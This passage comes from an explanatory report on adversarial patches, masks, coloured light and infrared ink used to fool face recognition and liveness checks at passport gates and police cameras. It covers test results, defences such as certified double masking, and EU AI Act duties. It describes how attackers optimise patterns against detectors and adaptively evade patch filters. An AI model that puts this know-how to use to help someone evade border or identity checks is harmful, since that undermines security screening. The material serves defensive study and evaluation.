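The detector would accept this face with some confidence, even though it gave the patch a suspicious score. It would reject a photograph that scored 0.9 everywhere. A detector could use the score of the most suspicious region instead of the average, but it might then reject people with plasters, tinted glasses or heavy make-up.

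Developers also have few examples of patches to train on. Fitzsimmons and Czajka count adversarial glasses among the objects used in presentation attacks, but they list neither patches nor adversarial glasses among the attacks in any of the 12 existing PAD datasets they cover. Almost all of the datasets consist of printed photographs, images replayed on screens, and masks, and one also includes make-up.

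### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

NIST IR 8491, the largest public test that Ngan and colleagues have reported, covers 82 algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran them on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion, NIST's term for dodging. The test used nine publicly documented types of attack, but the researchers named only three, which several developers' algorithms could detect well.

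The table gives the lowest miss rate any algorithm achieved on still images while rejecting 1% of genuine faces. The researchers also tested photographs and screens in close-up, so that the frame and the attacker's hands were out of view.

| Type of attack | Impersonation task | Evasion task |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, in close-up | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
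| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

These figures overstate how well any single product would do, because different algorithms did best on different attacks. In the evasion task, one algorithm from Kakao Brain missed none of the type 5 attacks, but it missed 57% of the silicone masks and 82% of the type 4 attacks. In NIST's summary of the study, Ngan said that some algorithms could catch two or three types of attack but none caught them all. Combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack and most evasion attacks.

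Type 4 attacks were the hardest to catch. In the evasion task, an algorithm from Aware missed only 1% of them when its threshold was strict enough to reject 19% of genuine faces, but few airports could run a gate with that many false rejections.

Error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases steeply, in close-ups that left out the edge of the paper and the hands around it. This suggests that some algorithms relied on these clues, which are absent when a patch is worn on the face.

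None of the three named types is an adversarial patch. Protective face masks come closest, because they cover part of a live face and some of those in the test had patterned fabric. But nobody had optimised the patterns, and none included facial features, unlike the adversarial mask in the corridor experiment. Two algorithms from Rank One caught every protective mask, but 18 of the 27 algorithms missed at least 51% of them, perhaps because some developers had decided to treat such masks as ordinary clothing. One of the undisclosed types might resemble a patch.

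The study covered only passive software on colour images of a single, cooperative person near the centre of the picture. It left out depth cameras, near-infrared cameras and challenge-response tests. Its findings still matter for borders because Ngan and colleagues report that checkpoints in some countries have no presentation attack detection (PAD) hardware and may rely on software that examines the image on a server.

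The evasion results are harder to apply to police cameras, which film people at a distance. Even if the software flagged only 1% of innocent passers-by as suspicious, police would have to decide whether to stop them because of something on their faces, usually a scarf or glasses.

### How often genuine people fail

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested commercial PAD products on new images. Its 2024 demonstration used well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), which has a DHS co-author, examined how PAD performs in worse conditions.

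The researchers recruited 634 volunteers in September 2024 and photographed them with three models of smartphone. Staff helped take some of the pictures, in office lighting or in near darkness. For others, volunteers followed on-screen instructions while an app took the picture automatically. The researchers then ran the images through nine passive products from different companies. Each company had set its product to reject about 1% of genuine faces.

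A product met the researchers' benchmark if it rejected fewer than 3% of genuine faces on every phone. Seven of the nine products met it in office light, four met it with the automatic app, and only one met it in near darkness. One product rejected almost nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung phone. In a statistical model of all the results, a typical product's false rejection rate rose from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in near darkness.

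This study included no attacks, so it doesn't measure how often checks miss patches or any other attack. Howard and colleagues warn that operators may loosen a check's threshold after installation if genuine users complain, which lets more attacks through even in good light. Passport gates have fixed cameras and better lighting than a dark room, so their error rates could be quite different.

### Three-dimensional adversarial pieces

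Yang, Liu and colleagues tested an impersonation attack against both face matching and presentation attack detection (PAD) in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023). They optimised the shape and colours of a piece that covers the eyes and nose, 3D-printed it and attached it to the wearer's face. They used 50 pairs of wearers and targets, and had no access to the internals of the commercial products they attacked.

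Four online PAD services, which judge ordinary colour images, accepted 46, 48, 41 and 48 of the 50 wearers as genuine. On three commercial recognition services, the wearers' average similarity to their targets rose from 9–24% to 75–84%.

The researchers also tested four complete devices: two phones with colour and depth cameras, and two access control systems with colour, depth and infrared cameras. To protect the manufacturers, they did not say which result belongs to which device.

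| Device | Wearers who passed both matching and PAD |
|---|---|
| S-1 | 23 of 50 |
| S-2 | 6 of 10 |
| S-3 | 7 of 10 |
| S-4 | 3 of 10 |

All four devices had a depth camera, and each accepted at least three wearers, so neither depth nor infrared sensing reliably stopped the attack. The sensors and software did provide some protection. On the first device, 33 of the 50 wearers looked enough like their targets to match, and PAD then stopped ten of those 33.

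It is less clear how much of the success came from optimisation. The researchers started each design from the target's features, so the piece was partly a mask of the target. In a digital test, starting from the target instead of random noise raised the success rate against one commercial service from 45% to 85%. In the physical test, the researchers did not compare their pieces with a plain 3D print of the target's eyes and nose, which might have passed some of the same devices.

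Yang and colleagues argue that flat patches are easier to catch because they leave visible traces in depth and infrared images. They support this with example images but give no detection rates. They also did not test challenge-response checks, though a wearer could probably blink or turn on request.

### Coloured light

An attacker can also optimise against the PAD software itself. For the coloured-light attack mentioned earlier, described in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) lit printed portraits with colours chosen to make a detector accept them as real faces. They did not test live people or worn patches, but the result is relevant to patches because it shows how much optimisation can change a detector's error rate.

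The attack was aimed mainly at CDCN++, a well-known research model that estimates depth from a colour image. In ordinary light, it accepted 7% of the printed portraits. Under the optimised colours, it accepted 96% in the best arrangement, and 88% of attempts passed the whole system, which also checked image quality and matched the face to the target.

Two commercial detectors did much better, accepting 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs taken under coloured light. The researchers had limited access to these products and chose the colours at random, so nobody knows how well an optimised attack would have done. They also give no acceptance rate for the same prints in ordinary light, so the few successes may have had nothing to do with the colours. One product required a view of the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper, and the other often rejected pictures taken in unusual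 light before examining the face.

Retraining CDCN++ on coloured images helped only a little. In digital tests, the share of fakes that fooled it fell from 100% to 85%, and the attack needed more queries. The retrained model was also worse at telling ordinary fakes from genuine faces. Given one of each at random, it rated the fake more suspicious 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the original.

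None of these tests used a depth camera, which would probably have rejected the portraits because a sheet of paper is flat, whatever the colour of the light on it.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka instead reflected a second face from a sheet of glass, so the camera recorded a blend of two people. They report that this evaded three PAD models. But their "genuine" faces were photographs on a laptop screen, and the models classed fewer than 7% of these as fake even without the attack. Models that accept so many plain screens are a weak test of any new method. They also did not use a camera that measures depth.

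### Patches for near-infrared cameras

Near-infrared cameras can be used to check that faces are real, and some systems also use them to recognise faces because the cameras work in the dark. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested ink patches that are almost invisible to the eye but appear dark on these cameras. They optimised the patches' shapes and positions using the scores that each model returned.

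In the physical test, the camera filmed about 350 frames as the wearer's head moved. The table gives the share of frames in which each research model failed to recognise the wearer.

| Model | Optimised ink | Randomly placed ink |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95% | 91% |
| LightCNN | 83% | 29% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80% | 14% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 71% | 50% |

The control showed that almost any ink defeated ResNeSt, so its 95% shows little about optimisation. The strongest evidence that optimisation matters comes from LightCNN-DVG, where it raised the failure rate by 66 percentage points.

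Wang and colleagues found that most infrared attacks suit dodging better than impersonation. Most of the methods they reviewed shine infrared light at the camera, and they reason that points of light can disturb a face's features more easily than they can imitate someone else's. The ink also did better at dodging in digital tests, succeeding in 65% of dodging attempts and 52% of impersonation attempts.

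Xie and colleagues did not test any PAD system or commercial product. They showed that recognition is still vulnerable to patches in near-infrared, but a near-infrared PAD check might detect the dark areas on the skin. Xie and colleagues used one common wavelength, 850 nanometres, and expect that cameras working at another wavelength could record the ink differently.

Together, the three attacks leave large gaps in the sensors and checks that researchers have tested:

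| Attack | PAD using colour images | Depth camera | Infrared PAD | Challenge-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-printed pieces (Yang and colleagues) | Four commercial services | Four commercial devices | Two of those devices | Not tested |
| Coloured light (Cao and colleagues) | One research model, two commercial products | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Infrared ink (Xie and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; recognition only | Not tested |

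### What the standards ask of a passport gate

ISO/IEC 30107, the international series of standards for PAD, defines a presentation attack as presenting an object or a human characteristic to the sensor to interfere with the system's policy. A worn adversarial patch fits this definition. The series also sets test requirements and defines the two error rates described above, so that different laboratories measure the same thing.

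The European standards body CEN applied the series to automated border control in *Personal identification* (2018), also known as CEN/TS 17262. It gives requirements and recommendations for gates that check faces or fingerprints, including guidelines on minimum accuracy. It describes how testers should make and use fake faces and fingerprints, which error rates to calculate, and how many trials they need. It also covers logging, privacy and ease of use, and leaves the choice of detection technology open. CEN approved it for provisional use, initially for three years, but that approval doesn't settle whether it is legally binding.

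Testers have to rate how much effort an attack takes, including the time needed and the attacker's access to the gate and to the target's face. Limited access to a gate offers less protection against a patch that transfers between models, because its designer can do most of the work at home on a public model.

The specification covers impostors, who want to match someone else's passport, and concealers, who want to avoid matching a watchlist. A gate may compare a concealer's live face with both the passport photograph and a watchlist photograph, in which case the concealer needs to match the first but not the second. Because both photographs show the same person, they normally have similar embeddings, and a patch that lowers one score will tend to lower the other.

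The CEN specification explicitly excludes attacks during enrolment. A gate could therefore meet it in full and still accept a morphed passport photograph, because the traveller would be showing the camera a real face.

### Why a pass does not cover optimised attacks

A PAD test estimates how often a system misses the attacks that the testers chose. The Kakao Brain algorithm missed none of 256 type 5 images, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.2% for that type if the images were independent. At the same setting, it missed 82% of type 4 images. Testing more type 5 images would have made the type 5 estimate more precise but would not have revealed the high miss rate for type 4.

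Optimisation can also defeat a detector on a type of attack it was trained to catch. The detector CDCN++ was trained on printed photographs and rejected 93% of them in ordinary light. When the attackers changed only the lighting, it accepted nearly all of them.

The reason is that a test measures an average, while an attacker looks for the exceptions. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1% of randomly chosen patterns. If an attacker can try 100 unrelated patterns, the chance that at least one works is

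$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. An optimiser does better than random guessing, because it uses each result to choose the next pattern.

A traveller can't make 100 attempts at a passport gate, so an attacker would have to find an attack that worked on another detector and hope it also worked on the gate's. This may be difficult, since the two commercial products in the coloured-light test had low acceptance rates. But that is uncertain, because the 3D-printed pieces got past products whose internals their designers never had access to.

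An impersonation patch also has to produce a match in the recognition model and pass PAD at the same time. The pattern that best imitates the target may also be the one PAD rates as most artificial, and making it look more natural may weaken the match. PAD can therefore make an attack harder even if it does not recognise patches, and this protection is separate from any gained by making the recognition model more resistant. To measure how much harder PAD makes an attack, testers would need to optimise patches against both models together and try them on a complete gate, with the same people also wearing plain and randomly patterned patches.

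## Can recognition models be made resistant to patches?

Researchers can make recognition models much harder to mislead, but each method protects mainly against the kinds of patch its designers planned for. Training a model on patches can lower its accuracy on ordinary faces and may not help against a patch of another shape. Software that finds and removes patches does well in many tests, but an attacker who knows how it works may be able to design a patch that evades it. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only patches up to a stated size, and nobody appears to have published one for face verification. At a staffed gate, asking people to take off their glasses may be more effective than any of these methods.

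### Training on patches

In adversarial training, the computer attacks the model while training it. At each step, it computes patches that mislead the current version of the model, then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite them:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{p \in P} \; L\big(f_\theta(A(x,p)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $y$ is the correct answer, and $A(x,p)$ is the picture with patch $p$ added. The loss $L$ is large when the model $f_\theta$ gets the answer wrong. The inner part finds the patch in the set $P$ that causes the largest loss, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to keep that loss low on average over all pictures.

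The formula does not limit the damage from patches outside the chosen set $P$, so a model trained on small squares may still fail against a patch shaped like spectacle frames. In practice, the computer also only approximates the worst patch in $P$, because an exact search would take too long.

One well-known version of adversarial training, Defence against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), trains on rectangular patches. Wang and colleagues reported that it made a face recognition model much more robust to adversarial spectacle frames. But *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020), which applies adversarial training to pairs of faces, points out that their test covered only ten people, all of them in the training data.

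DOA did much worse in a larger digital test in *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The model had to identify which of 100 people was in each picture. Without a defence, it was right for 89% of ordinary pictures and almost none of those with adversarial glasses, stickers or face masks. With DOA, accuracy rose to 25% for stickers but only 3% for glasses and 1% for face masks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 80%.

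Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing. If building each patch takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. The developer does this extra computing only once, and the finished model runs as fast as one trained the usual way.

Training on more varied patches is an obvious improvement. *IPG* (2025) describes a way to generate them, but notes that patches can appear in many places and calls a comprehensive defence an elusive goal.

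### Finding the patch and removing it

Another approach leaves the recognition model unchanged and removes patches from the picture first. A segmentation network, trained on pictures with patches, marks each pixel as patch or not. The software then blacks out the marked area and passes the rest to the recognition model.

Anomaly methods instead look for something unusual in the image, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, areas with unusually dense information, or areas that trigger very strong responses inside the network. Newer methods use image generators. *DisPatch* (2025), for instance, regenerates the whole image and then replaces the suspicious regions with the new version. This suits object detection, where any plausible background will do, but on a face, a generated pair of eyes could itself change the embedding.

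Liu and colleagues compared their segmentation network with Segment and Complete (SAC), the 2021 method mentioned earlier. The table gives the share of people the model named correctly.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Adversarial glasses | Sticker | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (DOA) | 80% | 3% | 25% | 1% |
| SAC | 93% | 31% | 91% | 79% |
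| New segmentation network | 94% | 91% | 93% | 87% |

Ordinary accuracy rose in the last two rows because the researchers had also trained the recognition model on faces with random areas covered. SAC detected stickers well but often missed glasses. The researchers trained the new network on irregular random shapes, which probably explains its advantage over SAC.

The largest comparison for person detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, covers 94 patches and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average precision for people was 31%. A defence called SAC raised it to 61%, and NutNet, the best method, raised it to 77%. SAC took 44 milliseconds per image and NutNet took 71. Another method, PAD, did almost as well as NutNet but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

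Defences again worked less well against patches unlike their training examples. Against the 2019 T-shirt pattern, SAC reached an average precision of only 34%. Retraining it on the benchmark's more varied patches, which did not include that pattern, raised this to 64%. Natural-looking patches also got past most defences, but they were weaker attacks, leaving average precision above 70% even with no defence.

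### Ordinary glasses, scarves and logos

A method that detects patches by looking for sharp edges and busy textures may also react to a patterned scarf or a printed logo. Ordinary glasses are at particular risk of being mistaken for a patch because they sit where adversarial glasses would. If the software blacks them out, it also removes the area around the eyes.

In tests, some defences caused recognition errors. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of ordinary faces, one model accepted 98% of genuine pairs with either segmentation method in place, but 89% with a method that smooths out busy texture. In the physical part of the person detector benchmark, PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them, so the detector missed them.

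An average over all travellers can hide this kind of error. Suppose a gate handles 10,000 people a day, 2,000 of them wear glasses, and the software wrongly blacks out 5% of those glasses. Even if all 100 people affected failed to match, overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. A useful test would report results separately for people in glasses, scarves and patterned clothes.

Wang and colleagues describe SentiNet, a method that cuts out the region of an image that most influenced the model's answer and pastes it onto other pictures. If the region changes the model's answers for those pictures too, SentiNet treats it as an attack. Ordinary glasses should usually pass this check, but some models are sensitive to any covering on the face. In the forehead patch experiment, an unoptimised piece of someone else's forehead defeated FaceNet in 68% of digital trials, so SentiNet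 could raise many false alarms on that model.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of the results above come from patches that researchers optimised against the recognition model or detector alone. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker also knows the defence and optimises the patch against the model and the defence together. This is a fairer test of a product that attackers can buy and study.

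In the 2025 benchmark, adaptive patches easily bypassed SAC, although it had roughly doubled average precision against ordinary patches. SAC finds patches with a neural network, so an attacker can optimise a pattern to mislead that network, just as they can with the detector SAC protects.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in their own segmentation network. To fix it, they divide the picture into an 8 × 8 grid and black out any square if the network marks more than about 7% of it. An attacker must then hide nearly the entire patch from the network. The extra covering lowered accuracy against non-adaptive glasses from 91% to 85%.

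Other defences held up better in the benchmark. PAD relies on a large, complex model that is difficult to optimise against, and DIFFender adds randomness. A later attacker might find a way around these difficulties, so they are weaker evidence of resistance than they may seem. Zmask and Jedi look for properties that patches seem to need in order to work, so a patch without those properties loses much of its strength.

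DOA has no separate filter for an attacker to evade, so an ordinary white-box attack on it is already adaptive. Its low scores in the table above may partly reflect this harder test.

### Double masking

A certified defence proves that no patch up to a certain size can change the output on a given picture, so it doesn't need a new filter for each new attack. The best-known example is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which works with any image classifier and doesn't need to recognise patches.

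The software has a fixed set of square masks, usually 36 in a 6 × 6 grid. They overlap enough that at least one mask completely covers a patch of the stated size, wherever it is. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, each mask must be 64 × 64, or about 8%. The software then follows three steps:

1. It makes 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask, and classifies them. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
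2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
3. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer from the first step.

To certify a clean test picture, the software runs the model on every copy of it that has one or two masks. There are 36 copies with one mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two different masks. If the model gives the right answer on all 666, no patch that fits inside a mask can change the output.

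For the proof, suppose the picture shows a dog, the model outputs "dog" for all 666 copies, and an attacker adds a patch to change the output to "cat". One of the masks, M, covers the patch completely. With M in place, the attacked and clean pictures are identical, so the model outputs "dog".

The attacker therefore cannot win at the first step, because the model labels at least one of the 36 copies "dog". To win at the second step, the attacker needs a copy that the model labels "cat" whichever second mask the software adds. But one of those second masks is M, which removes the patch, and the model has already labelled the clean picture "dog" with the same two masks.

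The third step could return "cat" only if "cat" were the majority answer. The copy with M would then differ from the majority and go through the second step. The patch is already gone from this copy, so the answer stays "dog" with every second mask, and the software returns "dog" before it reaches the third step.

Nothing in this argument depends on the pattern. It holds even if the attacker knows the model, the masks and the rules.

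### What certificates have achieved

Researchers usually measure certified defences on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model gets right and for which the proof holds. The table compares results for a patch covering about 2% of the picture.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best method before PatchCleanser | 55% | 26% |
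| PatchCleanser, 2021 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, 2024 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask, 2025 | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert, 2026 | 81.3% | 39.5% |

PatchCleanser reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it took 672 milliseconds per picture. That might be acceptable at a gate, but a camera recording 25 frames a second allows only 40 milliseconds per frame. With fewer masks, it took 79 milliseconds, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

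The guarantee weakens quickly as patches grow. Certified accuracy was 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the picture. It also varied with the shape and number of patches: in a sample of 500 pictures, it was 68% for one square covering 1% of the picture, 50% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area, and 46% for two squares of that size.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the highest figure in the table and uses a single round of masking. In the main version, at least six masks cover each possible patch. If the answers for the masked images disagree and one answer appears exactly six times, the software returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

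The theorems in *CertMask* cover how many masks are needed and where they go, but they don't show that this voting rule is safe. An attacker might design a patch that leaves the correct answer on seven copies instead of six and produces "cat" on most of the others. The software would then return "cat". Until someone rules this out, the 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. A single round isn't necessarily quicker either, because the formula in *CertMask* gives 1,176 masked copies for this setting.

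PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean test picture with a known answer, but a picture taken at a gate may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once to work out whether a picture is clean or contains a patch, and can issue a certificate in either case.

The researchers attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with real patches. Of the attacked pictures that misled the undefended model, MRCert correctly classified and certified 35% when the patch was 16 × 16 pixels and 25% when it was 32 × 32. PatchCURE could not certify any. The certificate assumes that the picture contains at most one patch and that the model would have been right without it. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

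### Certificates for object detectors

Certifying a detector is harder because it can report many objects in different places. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gave the first provable protection against patches that hide objects. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs the detector on masked copies of the picture. It guarantees only that the detector will draw a correctly labelled box over at least part of the object. That would be enough to raise an alarm about a person in a restricted area, though perhaps not to track them.

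*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects as earlier methods and lost only about 1% of performance on ordinary pictures. ObjectSeeker was still one of only two certified methods in the 2025 benchmark. With one patch in the picture, the YOLOv3 detector's average precision was 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet, which has no certificate. The attack was not adapted to the defenses, so NutNet's score could fall against an attacker who knew about it.

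Both certified methods work only if the patches are limited in size and number. Clothing with a pattern all over it, which worked best in the surveillance tests, could exceed those limits.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that list several things in one picture. The method might suit software that has to report whether a bag contains a knife, but not where.

### Why covering part of a face is costly

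Double masking needs a model that still works when large parts of the picture are missing. A photograph of a dog usually has plenty of clues, so hiding an ear or a paw makes little difference. Faces are harder because a face recognition model has to separate thousands of people by small differences, and the software has already cropped the picture to the face.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to normally trained models and certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs. In one model, a mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, compared with 50% to 59% for a mask over the centre. Signs for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when a mask hides the digits.

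A few weak positions are enough to ruin a certificate because all 666 answers must be right. Even if each were right 99.9% of the time and the errors were independent, all of them would be right for only

$$0.999^{666} \approx 0.51$$

or about half of the pictures.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the models on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, often near the centre. The better model's certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, but its ordinary accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The method probably works because some information remains around the hidden area.

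Similar training also works for face recognition models. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the software the patch's exact location, so any remaining errors came from covering the face, not from failing to find the patch.

| Training of the recognition model | Nothing covered | Glasses area covered | Face mask area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 64% | 62% |
| With random areas covered | 94% | 91% | 87% |

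The model only had to choose among 100 people. Comparing two faces, as a passport gate does, was harder for some models. The researchers tested five models at a threshold that accepts one impostor in 1,000, using their segmentation network to remove the patches. The models accepted 98% to almost 100% of genuine pairs in ordinary pictures, 80% to 99% after removing adversarial glasses, and 66% to 96% after removing face masks. Some of this loss may come from parts of patches that the network missed.

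Double masking has done poorly on faces. In the test with 100 people, accuracy with PatchCleanser was 63% against adversarial stickers, 5% against glasses and less than 1% against face masks. Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the size of the patches. A mask large enough to cover any pair of spectacle frames would also hide both eyes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that certified defences are rare in face recognition because the models are complex and faces contain much detail. In principle, double masking could treat a gate's decision as a choice between two classes, "same person" and "different person". It might be easier to certify that an impostor stays "different" than that a genuine traveller stays "same", since covering part of a face tends to lower its similarity to the reference. That would protect against impersonation, the error that matters most at a gate, but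 only if the patch fits inside a mask.

### Changing the checkpoint

Operators can also protect a system without changing the recognition model. They can ask travellers to remove glasses, hats and face masks, which carried most of the patterns in the physical tests. Some people cannot remove a bandage or will not remove a religious covering, so a gate needs an officer for these cases. This measure is not available for street cameras, because nobody is there to make the request.

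A second sensor helps if the same patch cannot defeat both and the system requires both to agree. A patch that defeats face recognition does not affect a fingerprint reader. But if the system accepts either a face or a fingerprint, the attacker needs to defeat only the weaker check.

Capturing several frames can also help, depending on how the system combines the results. Suppose that an impersonation patch produces a match in 10% of frames, a genuine traveller matches in 95%, and the results are independent. A gate that captures 20 frames and requires only one match would admit the impostor 88% of the time. If it required 15 matches, it would almost never admit the impostor and would still accept more than 99.9% of genuine travellers.

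Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the gate would work better if travellers had to turn their heads between pictures or if it used cameras at different angles. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends this idea with a system that interacts with the scene to improve its view. Its tests include patches optimised over many viewpoints, which are harder to counter by moving the camera. Unlike a gate, a watchlist search should not require several matches, because that makes it easier for a wanted person to avoid an alert.

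Where staff are available, the software can raise a warning when its answer changes as it covers different parts of the picture, and leave the decision to an officer instead of working out who is behind the patch. Detecting patches this way is also easier to certify. When Xiang and colleagues tested an older method of this kind with the same masks as PatchCleanser, its certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 74%, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested several such methods against real patches. On ImageNet, the share of attacks they handled was close to the certified share, so the certificates were a good guide to how the methods performed.

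The drawback is that anyone can trigger a warning on purpose. At a passport gate, this only sends the attacker to an officer, which an impostor wants to avoid. At a police camera, most warnings would come from ordinary scarves and glasses, which is the same problem that checks for fake faces have.

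## What do law and certification require?

EU law will require the makers of some border and police systems to protect those systems against adversarial examples, but not before December 2027. Under the current draft guidance, this duty would not apply to an ordinary passport gate. The UK and the US appear to have no public rule that requires testing with adversarial patches. In England and Wales, police can now designate protest areas where it is a crime to conceal one's identity. It is unclear whether this new offence covers wearing a pattern meant to prevent recognition if it leaves the face visible.

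### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its technical duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the European Commission interprets the list. The Commission released the draft for comment in May, and the final version may differ.

Much of what the law requires depends on whether a system performs "remote biometric identification", which means comparing people with a database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. A gate that compares a traveller only with the passport photograph does not do this.

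| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Passport gate that compares a face only with the passport photograph | No |
| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Yes |
| Live face recognition at a border crossing that searches connected databases | Yes |
| Police search of passers-by against a watchlist | Yes, where the Act permits it at all |
| Watchlist check at a fenced event, where people knowingly face the scanner | Not as remote identification |
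| Tower or camera that detects people approaching a land border | Yes |
| Software that looks for weapons or suspicious parcels | Not under the biometric or policing headings |
| Software that follows someone by the colour of their clothes | Not as biometric identification |

The Act bans most live identification by police in public places. The exceptions are searching for missing people, victims of certain crimes and suspects in certain serious crimes, and responding to imminent threats to life or of terrorism. A system remains high-risk even if an officer checks each alert, because the classification depends on the system's purpose.

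Presentation attack detection (PAD) usually takes the risk classification of the system it protects. Adding PAD to a gate that only verifies passports does not make the gate high-risk. PAD in a system that identifies people at a border generally counts as high-risk itself. Software that checks passport photographs for morphing falls outside the border heading, but it is high-risk if it helps officials decide on a visa.

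This leaves out verification gates, where impersonation matters most. The European Commission cites the Act's reasoning that verification probably has only a minor effect on people's rights, while remote identification can cover large numbers of people without their involvement. This reasoning concerns harm to travellers and has little to do with how easily an impostor could get through a gate or whether the gate is worth attacking.

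### What Article 15 says about adversarial examples

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change the systems' outputs. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to several listed attacks, including adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A patch worn in front of a camera fits that description.

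Legal and technical writers agree that this is a real duty. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) describes it as an explicit demand for protection from adversarial attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the article covers how a system behaves when someone tries to interfere with it, not theft or copying of the model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no required level of protection, such as a maximum attack success rate or a size of patch that a system must withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that the Act gives little detail and leaves the practical side to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that companies can follow to show that they comply. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in Article 15 and hope to inform those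 standards.

The standards will have to define a fair test. The maker of a border camera that detects people could test it with the well-known clothing patterns of 2019 and 2020, which mostly fail against newer detectors, and report an excellent result. A tester who optimised a new pattern against the same camera might get a much worse result. Unless a standard specifies what the attacker knows, both tests could count as adversarial testing.

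According to the European Commission, remote identification systems will need a third-party assessment, which may help because the assessor could ask what kind of patches the maker tried. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but this will reveal few dodging attacks, since a missed match normally leaves nothing to report.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk biometric, policing and border systems were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late.

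| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on most live police identification in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for biometric, policing and border systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Deadline for older AI components of the EU's large databases | 31 December 2030 |

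The duties normally apply to older systems only once their makers change the design significantly. However, older systems intended for public authorities, which include most police and border systems, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 111* gives AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before 2 August 2027. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list of these databases, which includes the Entry/Exit System. Any face recognition component the system already uses could therefore run for another four years before Article 15 applies to it.

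### Britain and the United States

No statute specifically governs British police use of face recognition. Forces rely on their own policies, which they try to keep consistent with data protection and human rights law (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that such policies could in principle provide a sufficient legal basis, but found that South Wales Police had too few safeguards.

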